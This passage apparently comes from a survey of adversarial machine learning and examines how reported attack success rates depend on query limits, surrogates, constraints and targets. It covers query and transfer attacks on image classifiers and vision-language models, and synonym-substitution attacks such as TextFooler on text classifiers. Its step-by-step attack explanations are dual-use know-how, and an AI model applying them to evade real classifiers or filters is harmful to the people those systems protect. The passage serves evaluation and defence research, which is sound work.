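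Diallo and Patras left out attacks that don't use gradients because their threat model covered only attackers who use them. In an exchange with them a few months before Eykholt and colleagues published, Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. He added that a published defence will attract new attacks, and that if resisting a fixed list of old ones were enough, hundreds of papers would already have succeeded.

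Rules that favour the attacker also cannot explain most of the changed numbers. Diallo and Patras had claimed robustness at ε = 8/255 against an attacker with access to the gradients. Carlini kept the same attacker and budget and corrected one line of the attack. Pintor and colleagues likewise changed the steps, losses and gradients in their repairs but not the budgets. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as protection against attackers who can send only 100 queries, but would still need to test it with a competent attack of that kind.

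Eykholt and colleagues have a stronger case about what the corrected numbers mean in practice. A robust accuracy of 0% shows that a model fails against someone who has its parameters and unlimited attempts, but not that a product containing the model would fail against an outsider who has neither. Their complaint also fits the low-frequency attack on diffusion purifiers better than the Sabre case, because the low-frequency attack isn't restricted to an ℓₚ budget. A developer who claimed robustness only within such a budget could fairly reply that the attack tests a different claim.

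## Query and transfer attacks: success against a model the attacker cannot read

An attacker without a model's parameters cannot compute the gradients that most of the attacks so far have relied on. The two main alternatives are query attacks and transfer attacks. A query attack sends inputs to the target model and uses the outputs to decide how to change the next input. A transfer attack creates adversarial examples on a surrogate model and then tries them on the target. The success rates of both depend on the exact target and on the attacker's access to it, and a second team trying to reproduce the result often cannot match both conditions.

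### Estimating a gradient from the model's answers

The simplest query attack measures each slope by trial. The attacker raises one feature by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the scores z that come back:

slope for feature i ≈ (z(x + h·eᵢ) − z(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

This formula is the finite-difference estimate, where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The four-feature malware detector from the first section gave the file (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.8. If the attacker changes the first feature to 0.61, the score is 0.82, and at 0.59 it is 0.78. The slope is therefore 0.04/0.02 = 2, which is exactly the first weight. Repeating this for every feature takes eight queries in total and gives the attacker all four weights. The attacker can then take the same fast gradient sign step as someone who had read them.

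Images require many queries, because estimating a gradient this way takes two queries for every number in the image. One gradient for a 784-pixel MNIST digit takes 1,568 queries, and ten steps of PGD take 15,680. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. A 299 × 299 colour photograph takes 536,406 queries per gradient.

Later attacks use fewer queries. Some estimate the slope along random directions that change many pixels at once. Others, such as the Square attack in AutoAttack, search at random for changes that bring the model closer to an error, without estimating a gradient.

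Many services return only a label. If the four-feature detector answers just "malicious" or "harmless", a change of 0.01 never alters the answer and every estimated slope is zero. A label-only attack can instead start from a file the detector accepts, such as a harmless one with features (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8), and search for the boundary between it and the malicious file. It tries the halfway point and keeps halving the interval. After ten queries, it locates the boundary about 30% of the way from the malicious file to the harmless one. No feature there has moved by more than 0.12, so the change fits a budget of 0.15. The attack then queries points near the boundary to find which small changes flip the label, and uses the results to shrink the total change.

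How much the service reveals can matter more than the choice of attack. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows. They report that, for targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks that see the scores of all classes succeed almost every time.

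Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for this setting. They adapted the Square attack to it, and their version easily beat the earlier attack, but a label-only attack called SignFlip mostly did better than both. Since SignFlip had less information, the two score-based attacks must have been using the scores poorly.

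### Success against the number of queries

Let qᵢ be the number of queries an attack needs for image i, or infinity if it never succeeds. The success rate at a query limit q is the share of images that need no more than q:

S(q) = (1/N) Σ 1{qᵢ ≤ q}

In a hypothetical example with ten images, all correctly classified before the attack, attack A succeeds on six, after 10, 20, 40, 80, 150 and 300 queries, and never succeeds on the other four. Attack B succeeds on all ten, after 200, 300, 400, 500, 600, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 queries.

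| Query limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0% |
| 300 | 60% | 20% |
| 800 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 100% |

The success-rate curves for attacks A and B cross at 800 queries. A paper that limits attacks to 300 queries would report that A succeeds three times as often as B, while a paper that allows 10,000 would report that B succeeds more often.

Papers often report the average number of queries as well, usually over successful images only, so the average is hard to interpret without the query limit and the success rate. Attack A averages 100 queries and attack B averages 1,430, although B succeeds on every image. Lowering the limit to 1,000 cuts B's average to 543 because its three hardest images no longer count as successes.

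Measuring attacks by running time instead of query count can change which one ranks higher, just as changing the query limit can. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of the answers so far, which takes the attacker a lot of computation. RayS needs little computation to choose its queries. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at low query counts, but RayS was well ahead when they measured both by running time. When the target returned all its scores, the Square attack beat a version of BayesOpt on both measures.

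They had wanted to include another BayesOpt-type attack, by Ru and colleagues, because its published success rate was higher. The released code ran extremely slowly and the attack did not succeed. They report that Ru and colleagues did not respond to questions about how to replicate the results. The cause of the failed reproduction is unknown.

### Borrowing a gradient from a surrogate

A transfer attack can do all its searching offline. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate for the four-feature detector and takes one fast gradient sign step on it with ε = 0.15. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the second weight only, the real detector's score falls from 0.8 to −0.1 and the file gets through. If it has the wrong sign for the fourth weight only, the score falls to 0.2 and the detector catches the file. The attack can therefore work even if the surrogate has some signs wrong, as long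 as the target gives those features little weight.

Query and transfer attacks can also be combined. Tashiro and colleagues showed that their attack ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose its query directions, needed fewer queries than Square, but they gave Square no surrogates. Suya and colleagues later gave both attacks the same four surrogates. Their version of Square first submits transfer examples, then runs the normal query attack on the images for which these fail.

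| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The average can fall this far if most images need only one query. For example, if 95% of images needed one query each and the rest needed the usual 2,317, the average would be 117. The remaining images are probably harder than usual, so the real split may be different. Either way, most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage came from having surrogates at all.

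### What a second team has to match

For a black-box success rate to recur, the second run needs the same attack and perturbation budget and also has to agree on these points:

- **Query limit and type of answer.** A rate at 10,000 queries with full scores is no guide to the rate at 1,000 queries with labels.
- **Starting point.** Square begins with random noise, and in one of Suya and colleagues' tests this noise alone fooled the target on about 35% of images at the first query. Label-only attacks may begin from an image of another class, and a different image can lead to a different part of the boundary.
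- **Surrogate.** Its architecture and training data affect which changes look promising.
- **Target.** Two networks of the same design have different parameters if their developers train them separately, and a commercial model can change without notice.
- **Preprocessing.** Resizing, cropping or compressing an image can remove part of the attacker's change before the classifier receives it.
- **Goal.** Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones.

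*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the size of the last two effects. The momentum attack MI fooled an ordinary network on 85.7% of images when any wrong label counted as success, but its success rate stayed below 3% when the network had to give a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker.

For preprocessing, they tested two filters that clean an image before classification, NRP and the diffusion purifier DiffPure. An attack called PI succeeded on 93.3% of images behind NRP and 20.4% behind DiffPure. CDA, which uses a trained generator to produce its changes, succeeded on 3.9% behind NRP and 62.0% behind DiffPure, so which attack looked better depended on the filter. The classifier misread 9.8% of unaltered images behind NRP, so CDA did worse there than making no changes.

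### FAIL: how success falls with the attacker's knowledge

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of these conditions. FAIL stands for four things an attacker may lack: knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm and the training instances, and leverage, the ability to change every feature. Suciu and colleagues removed these one at a time and ran JSMA, a targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time, against a small network that classifies MNIST digits. The table compares success on the attacker's own model with success on the target when the attacker submits every example. Each row covers 100 attacks.

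| Attacker's limitation | Own model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| Cannot see a 3-pixel border of the image | 67% | 3% |
| Cannot see a 6-pixel border | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has half as many neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Knows 70% of the training set | 93% | 18% |
| Can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
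| Can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Success on the attacker's own model is a very poor predictor of success on the target. The attack almost never failed on the surrogate with one fewer layer, yet nine in ten examples failed on the target. With 100 attacks per row, the fall from 80% is far beyond sampling error, but the difference between 18% and 20% is well within it.

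Earlier work reported that more than 80% of such examples transfer and that the surrogate's architecture hardly matters. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the earlier team built its surrogate's training set with a special augmentation method, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target. This is plausible, since most adversarial examples made on such a close copy would also fool the target, but Suciu and colleagues did not build such a surrogate to check. Their own rates come from one attack on one small network, so these rates are better evidence that the choice of surrogate matters than of how often attacks transfer today.

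### Do newer transfer attacks beat older ones?

Researchers have published many transfer attacks since then, usually claiming to beat the previous best. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 of them, published from 2018 to 2023, with PGD as a baseline. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four standard networks classify correctly, and limited perturbations to ε = 16/255 under ℓ∞. In the main comparison, the attacker's surrogate was ResNet-50, or a modified version of it for attacks that refine the surrogate.

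Five of the attacks transform the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on the surrogate's peculiarities. DI resizes and pads the image at random, TI shifts it, SI scales its pixel values, VT adds noise, and Admix blends in part of another image. Each can average the gradient over several transformed copies per step.

The number of copies explains some of the reported progress. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images and DI with one copy on 65.38%. This comparison favours VT, the newer attack, and Zhao and colleagues found others like it in earlier papers. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.46% of images. The standard error for 5,000 images is about 0.6 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the reversal.

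The next table uses five copies for each of these attacks. The rates cover all 5,000 images, so the first row shows each target's ordinary errors.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 22.2% |
| PGD | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| DI (2019) | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 22.9% |
| TI (2019) | 96.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% | 22.9% |
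| SI (2020) | 93.8% | 61.8% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| VT (2021) | 95.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 22.8% |
| Admix (2021) | 86.7% | 53.4% | 26.5% | 22.7% |
| RFA (2021) | 77.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% | 62.0% |
| GAPF (2021) | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 23.4% |

DI, one of the two oldest of the five attacks, beats the other four on each of the first three targets, but age alone does not explain the results. GAPF, which trains a generator to produce the changes, and RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, both do far better than DI on some targets, though they need extra training. Among the attacks that stabilize the gradient with momentum, the newest, PI, beats the oldest, MI, by 92.1% to 85.7% on DenseNet-121.

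PGD and the five transformation attacks barely raised the error rate of the adversarially trained network, which misclassifies 22.2% of the images without any attack. RFA raised it to 62.0%, which the formula from the first section converts to a success rate of about 51% on the images the network initially classified correctly. According to Zhao and colleagues, RFA's perturbation budget was twice the one used to train the network.

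Zhao and colleagues tested the main idea of Admix and each of the other attacks. Several of the original attacks include other techniques, which they removed so that only one thing varied. The full published attacks could therefore have higher success rates than the table gives. In their tests, adding a technique from another category mostly did not change the ranking within a category.

They also repeated the experiments five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results each time, and the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. None of the 23 original papers included such an analysis.

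A surrogate model can be inaccurate and still produce attacks that transfer well. Attacks built on an unmodified ResNet-50 succeeded against DenseNet-121 79.6% of the time. The rate was 99.5% with a version of ResNet-50 that an attack called IAA had tuned for transfer, although that version classified only 34.9% of unaltered images correctly and its outputs were less like the target's. Zhao and colleagues see a clear negative correlation between transfer and both accuracy and output similarity. Six surrogates and one target are thin evidence for that, and two of the modified surrogates transferred better than the original with no change in either property. Still, the result makes it unsafe to choose a surrogate by its accuracy.

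Attacks with the same budget ε also differed in how visible their changes were. Nearly all the transfer attacks altered images more noticeably than PGD, and the highly successful generators were among the most noticeable. When ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of altered images, they judged the generators' images to have the lowest quality. The generators may therefore owe part of their success to making more visible changes within the same ε.

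A larger comparison, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), covers more than 100 transfer attacks in one framework. It also finds that some of these attacks fail to beat established baselines and that earlier comparisons may have been unfair.

### Equal steps or equal time

Zhao and colleagues made the comparison fair by equalizing settings such as the number of copies. Suya and colleagues object to using the number of steps as the common measure, because an attacker cares about time and money. They ran 11 transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using four surrogates at once. In the targeted test on DenseNet-201, they gave every attack either 100 steps or 30 minutes per batch of five images.

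The MIDI-FGSM attack had a slightly lower success rate than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but a higher one after the same amount of time, because it runs nearly twice as fast and fits in nearly twice as many steps. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% during the run, so stopping the test early would have made it look ineffective. With only 100 images, chance could explain a small lead for either attack, though not a rise that large.

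More attack steps do not always raise success on the target. Zhao and colleagues found that the success of momentum attacks peaks within about ten steps and can then fall, probably because the perturbation begins to overfit the surrogate. Suya and colleagues also saw success peak at around ten steps against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising. Against DenseNet-201, the attack fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept increasing for several minutes.

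This makes the attack's success rate hard to state. A researcher with access to the target can plot the whole curve and report its peak. An attacker with one submission per image must choose when to stop without seeing that curve, and can't rely on success or loss on the surrogates to make that choice. A second team that fixes the number of steps in advance should expect a lower rate than the peak.

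### Vision-language models

Recent transfer attacks often target vision-language models, which process images and text together, and many studies of these attacks measure something other than classification. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compares attacks on image-text retrieval, in which a model has to find the text that belongs to an image. In one comparison, the SimVLA attack scored 57.18% when retrieval counted as correct only if the right text came first, and 27.34% when the right text could be anywhere in the first ten. An older attack, SGA, scored 36.07% and 12.20%. Without these details, a reader cannot compare a reported "57% success" with a misclassification rate.

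The same study also tests whether changes prepared for retrieval carry over to a classification task, visual entailment, in which a model decides whether an image supports a sentence. Its other targets include commercial models such as GPT-5-Mini.

An attack can lose much of its success when it is moved to a new task. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) prepared image changes for retrieval and tested them on captioning and visual grounding (locating the object a phrase describes). All the attacks it tested transferred notably less well to these tasks. The captioning test also changed the dataset and the target model, so the drop there can't be attributed to the task alone.

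*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) examines how the models' components could cause attacks to fail to transfer. A large vision-language model typically has an encoder that turns the image into numbers and a language model that uses them to write an answer. Different encoders were sensitive to different parts of the same image, and the language model did not necessarily use the parts an encoder was sensitive to. For one existing attack, the correlation between the regions it changed and the regions relevant to the text was only 0.05. If an attack changes parts of the image that the target largely ignores, a high success rate on the surrogate's encoder will not carry over to the full model.

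### When the provider changes the target

Researchers can download a published network and attack it again years later, but they usually cannot repeat an attack on a commercial service, because the provider can replace the model, the list of labels or the preprocessing without changing the web interface. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) cites successful transfer attacks on Bard and GPT-4V. Google has replaced Bard with Gemini, so nobody outside the company can repeat the Bard experiment on the original system.

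Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on Google Cloud Vision's image classification, using 100 altered images per attack. PGD succeeded on 55%, most transfer attacks on 59% to 68%, and GAPF on 94%. With so few images, the differences within the 59% to 68% group are too small to rank those attacks, but GAPF's lead over them is clear. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the version of the service, and there seems to be no published repeat on a later version. If a new team got 40% for PGD, it would be hard to tell whether the model had improved or the drop came from a different sample or a change in preprocessing.

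The service uses its own labels instead of ImageNet's, so they counted a success whenever its top label for the altered image differed from its top label for the original. A change from "Labrador" to "dog" therefore counts as a success, even though both labels are right. An update that only reorganized the labels could raise or lower the rate without making the model any easier or harder to fool. Their main comparison has no row for random noise of the same size, which would have shown roughly how often the top label changes without an attack.

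Researchers can make tests of these attacks easier to check by saving the original and altered images, the model's full answers and the date. For a transfer attack, a later team can resend the same files and see which answers have changed.

Saved images are less useful for a query attack. They show whether the old adversarial examples still work, but an attacker querying the updated service would get different answers and so end up with different images. To measure the attack's current success rate, the team has to run it again from the start and pay for every query.

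## Text attacks: success rates once the meaning must be kept

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot alter them by tiny amounts, as they can when making a pixel slightly darker. The smallest change to a text is a different letter or word, which a careful reader can see. A budget such as ε = 8/255 therefore has no direct equivalent for text. Researchers can limit how many words an attack changes, much as an ℓ₀ budget limits the number of changed pixels, but changing "good" to "bad" alters only one word and reverses the meaning.

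Researchers can usually assume that a small change to an image leaves its correct label the same, but with text someone has to check. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the attack TextFooler changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier's output went from 99% positive to 100% negative, which is clearly a mistake. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a less convincing example from the same attack. The original review praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and the altered one describes "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier again switched from positive to negative, but many readers would agree with it. Both examples count as successes if they pass the attack's filters.

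### A film review, word by word

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, is a typical word-substitution attack. It needs only the classifier's scores, and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
2. Propose substitutes for the highest-ranked word.
3. Discard any substitute that breaks a constraint, for example because it is a different part of speech or too far from the original in meaning.
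4. Keep the remaining substitute that lowers the score most, then move to the next word. Stop when the classifier gets the text wrong or there are no words left to change.

To measure closeness in meaning, the attack uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the cosine, so a minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same as a maximum distance of about 0.45. This limit is the closest equivalent of ε for text, but words with quite different meanings can have similar vectors. "Good" and "bad" can, because they appear in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses vectors adjusted to move opposites further apart.

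A toy sentiment classifier adds up word weights: 1.5 for "clever", 1.3 for "moving", 0.2 for "film", −0.6 for "weak" and 0 for the other words in the review below. It converts the sum z into a probability of a positive review, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The attack in this example accepts substitutes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

| Step | Text | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A clever and moving film with a weak ending | 92% |
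| Delete "clever" | A and moving film with a weak ending | 71% |
| Delete "moving" | A clever and film with a weak ending | 75% |
| Delete "film" | A clever and moving with a weak ending | 90% |
| Delete "weak" | A clever and moving film with a ending | 95% |
| Replace "clever" | A crafty and moving film with a weak ending | 67% |
| Replace "moving" | A crafty and shifting film with a weak ending | 25% |

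The attack succeeded, but "shifting" is a synonym for the wrong sense of "moving". The next table lists the substitutes available to the attack.

| Word | Substitute | Cosine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | smart | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| clever | crafty | 0.72 | −0.2 |
| clever | stupid | 0.35 | −2.5 |
| moving | touching | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| moving | stirring | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| moving | shifting | 0.55 | −0.5 |

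If the minimum cosine is 0.7, the attack has to use "stirring" instead of "shifting". The score is 45%, so the attack still succeeds. At 0.9 it can only produce "a smart and touching film", which scores 87%, so it fails. All three runs use the same classifier and search.

Attackers can rarely try every combination of word substitutions. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with ten substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰.

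Other attacks change one or more of these steps:

- **HotFlip** needs white-box access. It uses the gradient to estimate which letter or word swap would raise the loss most, so it doesn't have to test every swap.
- **PWWS** takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It ranks a word by its influence multiplied by the gain from its best synonym.
- **BERT-Attack** hides a word and asks the language model BERT to fill the gap. The suggestions fit the sentence, but "terrible" fits "the film was ..." as well as "wonderful" does.
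- **GBDA** is also white-box. It gives each position a set of word probabilities, which can change smoothly, adjusts them with gradients and then draws words from them.

### What people thought of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues re-evaluated TextFooler and GeneticAttack. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most successful ones and changes them further. Alzantot and colleagues introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) and reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

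Morris and colleagues thought asking about similarity was too lenient, since two sentences with opposite meanings look similar if they share most of their words. They showed people both texts and asked them to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples. They counted an example as valid only if its average rating was at least 4 ("agree").

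TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges shown a mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler identified 69.2% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but they mistook 43% of the altered reviews for real ones.

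The raters were paid crowd workers, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the low scores, though. Someone clicking at random would average 3, which could have pulled a good attack's rating down towards the middle, but similar panels gave examples from a stricter attack average ratings of about 4.

### The same attack with stricter thresholds

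Morris and colleagues then used people's judgements to choose new thresholds. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally keeps a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the cosines of the word pairs, and raised the minimum cosine from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They also generated examples at five thresholds for whole-sentence similarity. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. They added the grammar checker to the filters, kept TextFooler's search, and called the result TFAdjusted.

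The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers. The success rates cover only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. IMDB and MR contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. In SNLI and MNLI, the classifier must predict whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
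|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, even though the Yelp examples still scored slightly below the required 4. The grammar check accounted for little of the drop. On MR, removing only that check from TFAdjusted raised its success rate from 10.6% to 11.6%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the word threshold raised it to 52.9%.

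The original success rates were easy to repeat. Jin and colleagues reported 85.0% for IMDB and 86.7% for MR, almost exactly the figures in the table. A second team could reproduce the number exactly and still be wrong to conclude that 85% of reviews can be altered to fool BERT without changing their meaning. Text attacks received high reproducibility ratings in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study, but those ratings do not reflect whether the altered text keeps its meaning.

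One objection to the lower figures is that an attack only needs to preserve the correct label, since that is all a classifier has to get right. Changing "pizza" to "pasta" in a glowing restaurant review changes its meaning but leaves it positive. The people in the 2018 study could thus have classified GeneticAttack's texts correctly even though later judges thought the meaning had changed. TFAdjusted would reject some of these texts, so its 10.6% may understate how often a classifier can be fooled without changing the correct label. However, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic measures with human judgement and found that most attacks fooled the classifiers but often used unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

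The low rates don't prove that BERT is robust, because TFAdjusted swaps only single words and a fixed threshold will reject some good synonyms. Morris and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but leave open how the models would handle good paraphrases.

Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's altered texts made a classifier more robust. But Morris and colleagues trained five BERT models with these texts, five with TFAdjusted's and five with neither, and found no significant difference in robustness. Results varied considerably between models that differed only in their random starting point. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model of each kind and happened to see an improvement.

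### Shared toolkits and the ranking of attacks

TextAttack is a software toolkit that builds every attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a method of proposing changes and a search method. Researchers can change one part without changing the others. Morris and colleagues used it to rebuild 16 published attacks and compared some of the success rates with those in the original papers.

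| Attack | Target | Originally reported | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| GeneticAttack | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| PSO | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |

AG News is a set of news stories sorted by topic, and an LSTM is an older type of neural network. The IMDB runs used only 100 reviews, but sampling error cannot explain gaps of 15 and 24 points. These are replications, because the toolkit has its own code and trained models.

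Some gaps have a likely cause. TextAttack's version of GeneticAttack applies a stricter check on whether each new word fits its context, which lowers the success rate. For PSO, which moves a swarm of altered texts towards the best ones found so far, the toolkit combines the synonym lists for three datasets, so the attack has more words to try. The results for BAE, which like BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest words, are harder to explain. Morris and colleagues give a reason why its rates on LSTMs should be higher, but it doesn't cover the 13-point gap on BERT.

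The toolkit's settings for what counts as success also vary widely between attacks. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, BERT-Attack requires only 0.2, and PWWS has no similarity threshold.

Published rankings of attacks can reverse when the attacks are run under the same constraints. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for GeneticAttack. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR with identical constraints. Under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler's own search on 91.1%. Under a stricter set, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser constraints. TextFooler's search did need far fewer queries under those constraints, 77 per review compared with 3,226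 for the genetic search.

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack for a larger comparison. They combined each search method with three search spaces, each made up of a source of substitutes and its constraints. The next table gives attack success rates against a BERT classifier on 500 MR reviews. HowNet is a database that breaks word meanings into basic units.

| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
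|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Words ranked as in PWWS | 21.0% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| Beam search, keeping the best 8 texts | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Genetic search | 21.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| PSO | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% |

With word vectors, changing the search method changes the success rate by less than five points, but keeping beam search and switching from word vectors to HowNet raises it by 59 points. A paper that introduces a new search method along with new substitutes or constraints can easily credit the search with an improvement that came from the substitutes or constraints. TextFooler's ranking by deletion did no better than a random order on these short reviews when substitutes came from word vectors. The ranking helped more on the longer Yelp reviews, where it raised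 the success rate with HowNet from 72.3% to 91.9%.

As with image attacks, the order of the methods also depends on the query limit. On Yelp and MR, methods that start by ranking the words lead at low limits, and slower searches overtake them at higher ones. Yoo and colleagues left out one published attack, by Zhang and colleagues, because they could not replicate its results. Zhang and colleagues had claimed that their attack outperformed GeneticAttack, but they did not apply GeneticAttack's constraints on meaning.

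*OpenAttack* (2020) presents a second toolkit with a similar purpose, which started with 12 attacks. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), OpenAttack allows more flexible attack designs than TextAttack, and the two offer complementary sets of attacks. As with the image libraries, a toolkit's name alone does not identify the settings used.

### Newer classifiers and automatic judges

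TextFooler and BERT-Attack are still used as standard tests. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) ran them on several models and defined robustness as 1 minus the share of attacks that succeed. Under that definition, the BERT classifier in Morris and colleagues' MR test has a robustness of 0.13 with TextFooler's constraints and 0.89 with TFAdjusted's.

*SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares altered texts on surrogate models and transfers them to the target. It reports a 97.9% success rate on IMDB against a BERT classifier defended by SHIELD. It also attacks Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, all old models by 2026, on news topics and Yelp reviews. High success rates such as 97.9% are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the altered texts people would still label the same way. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues, who reported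 that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning.

A large language model can classify text without any training on the task. In the process that *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes, the model receives an instruction and the text and answers in ordinary words, which a program converts into a label. The paper counts a changed sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its meaning. A second team trying to reproduce the success rate has more to match, because the wording of the instruction and the conversion of answers can both affect it. If the model calls a review "mixed", one program might count that as an error and another might ask the model again. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mamta and Cocarascu that larger models remain easy to mislead with small changes to words and letters that keep the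 meaning.

Some attacks rewrite whole sentences. *destroR* (2025), which studies attacks on Bangla classifiers, includes paraphrasing and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back). Comparing individual words is a poor way to check whether such rewrites keep the original meaning, and human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as judges.

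*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess five attacks that use only the classifier's predicted label. On MR, scores ranged from 60.6% to 66.2% for preserved meaning and from 28.4% to 38.0% for natural fluency. LBA, the attack the paper proposes, scored highest on both, but its lead over Texthoaxer in preserved meaning was less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too small to rank the two.

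A language model used as a judge can make the same kind of mistake as the classifier under attack. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the unaltered MR reviews correctly, so it made some errors even without an attack. A judge may reject a valid adversarial example if a strange synonym misleads it as well as the classifier, or accept an invalid one if it overlooks a changed word. Morris and colleagues suggest mixing pairs with obvious answers into future surveys to identify careless workers, and the same check would work for a language model. As with images, saving the altered texts also lets people or a newer model judge them again.

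Researchers can have a judge check afterwards whether an attack's results keep the original meaning, or they can build that requirement into the search. The two methods can give different success rates. If an attack succeeds on 90% of texts and a judge rejects 56.5% of the results, 39% of the texts have a confirmed adversarial example. The true share may be higher, because the attack stopped at its first success on each text. In the toy review, the attack used "shifting", which a judge would probably reject. "Stirring" would also have fooled the classifier, and a search with the right constraint would have found it.

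### Spammers don't need exact synonyms

A spammer has no reason to preserve every shade of meaning. The message only has to get past the filter and persuade someone to click a link or call a number, so the spammer can use bad grammar or write a completely new message. Morris and colleagues agree that some attackers need fewer constraints. They mention people who download illegal PDFs knowing that someone has altered the file, and who don't mind as long as the content is intact.

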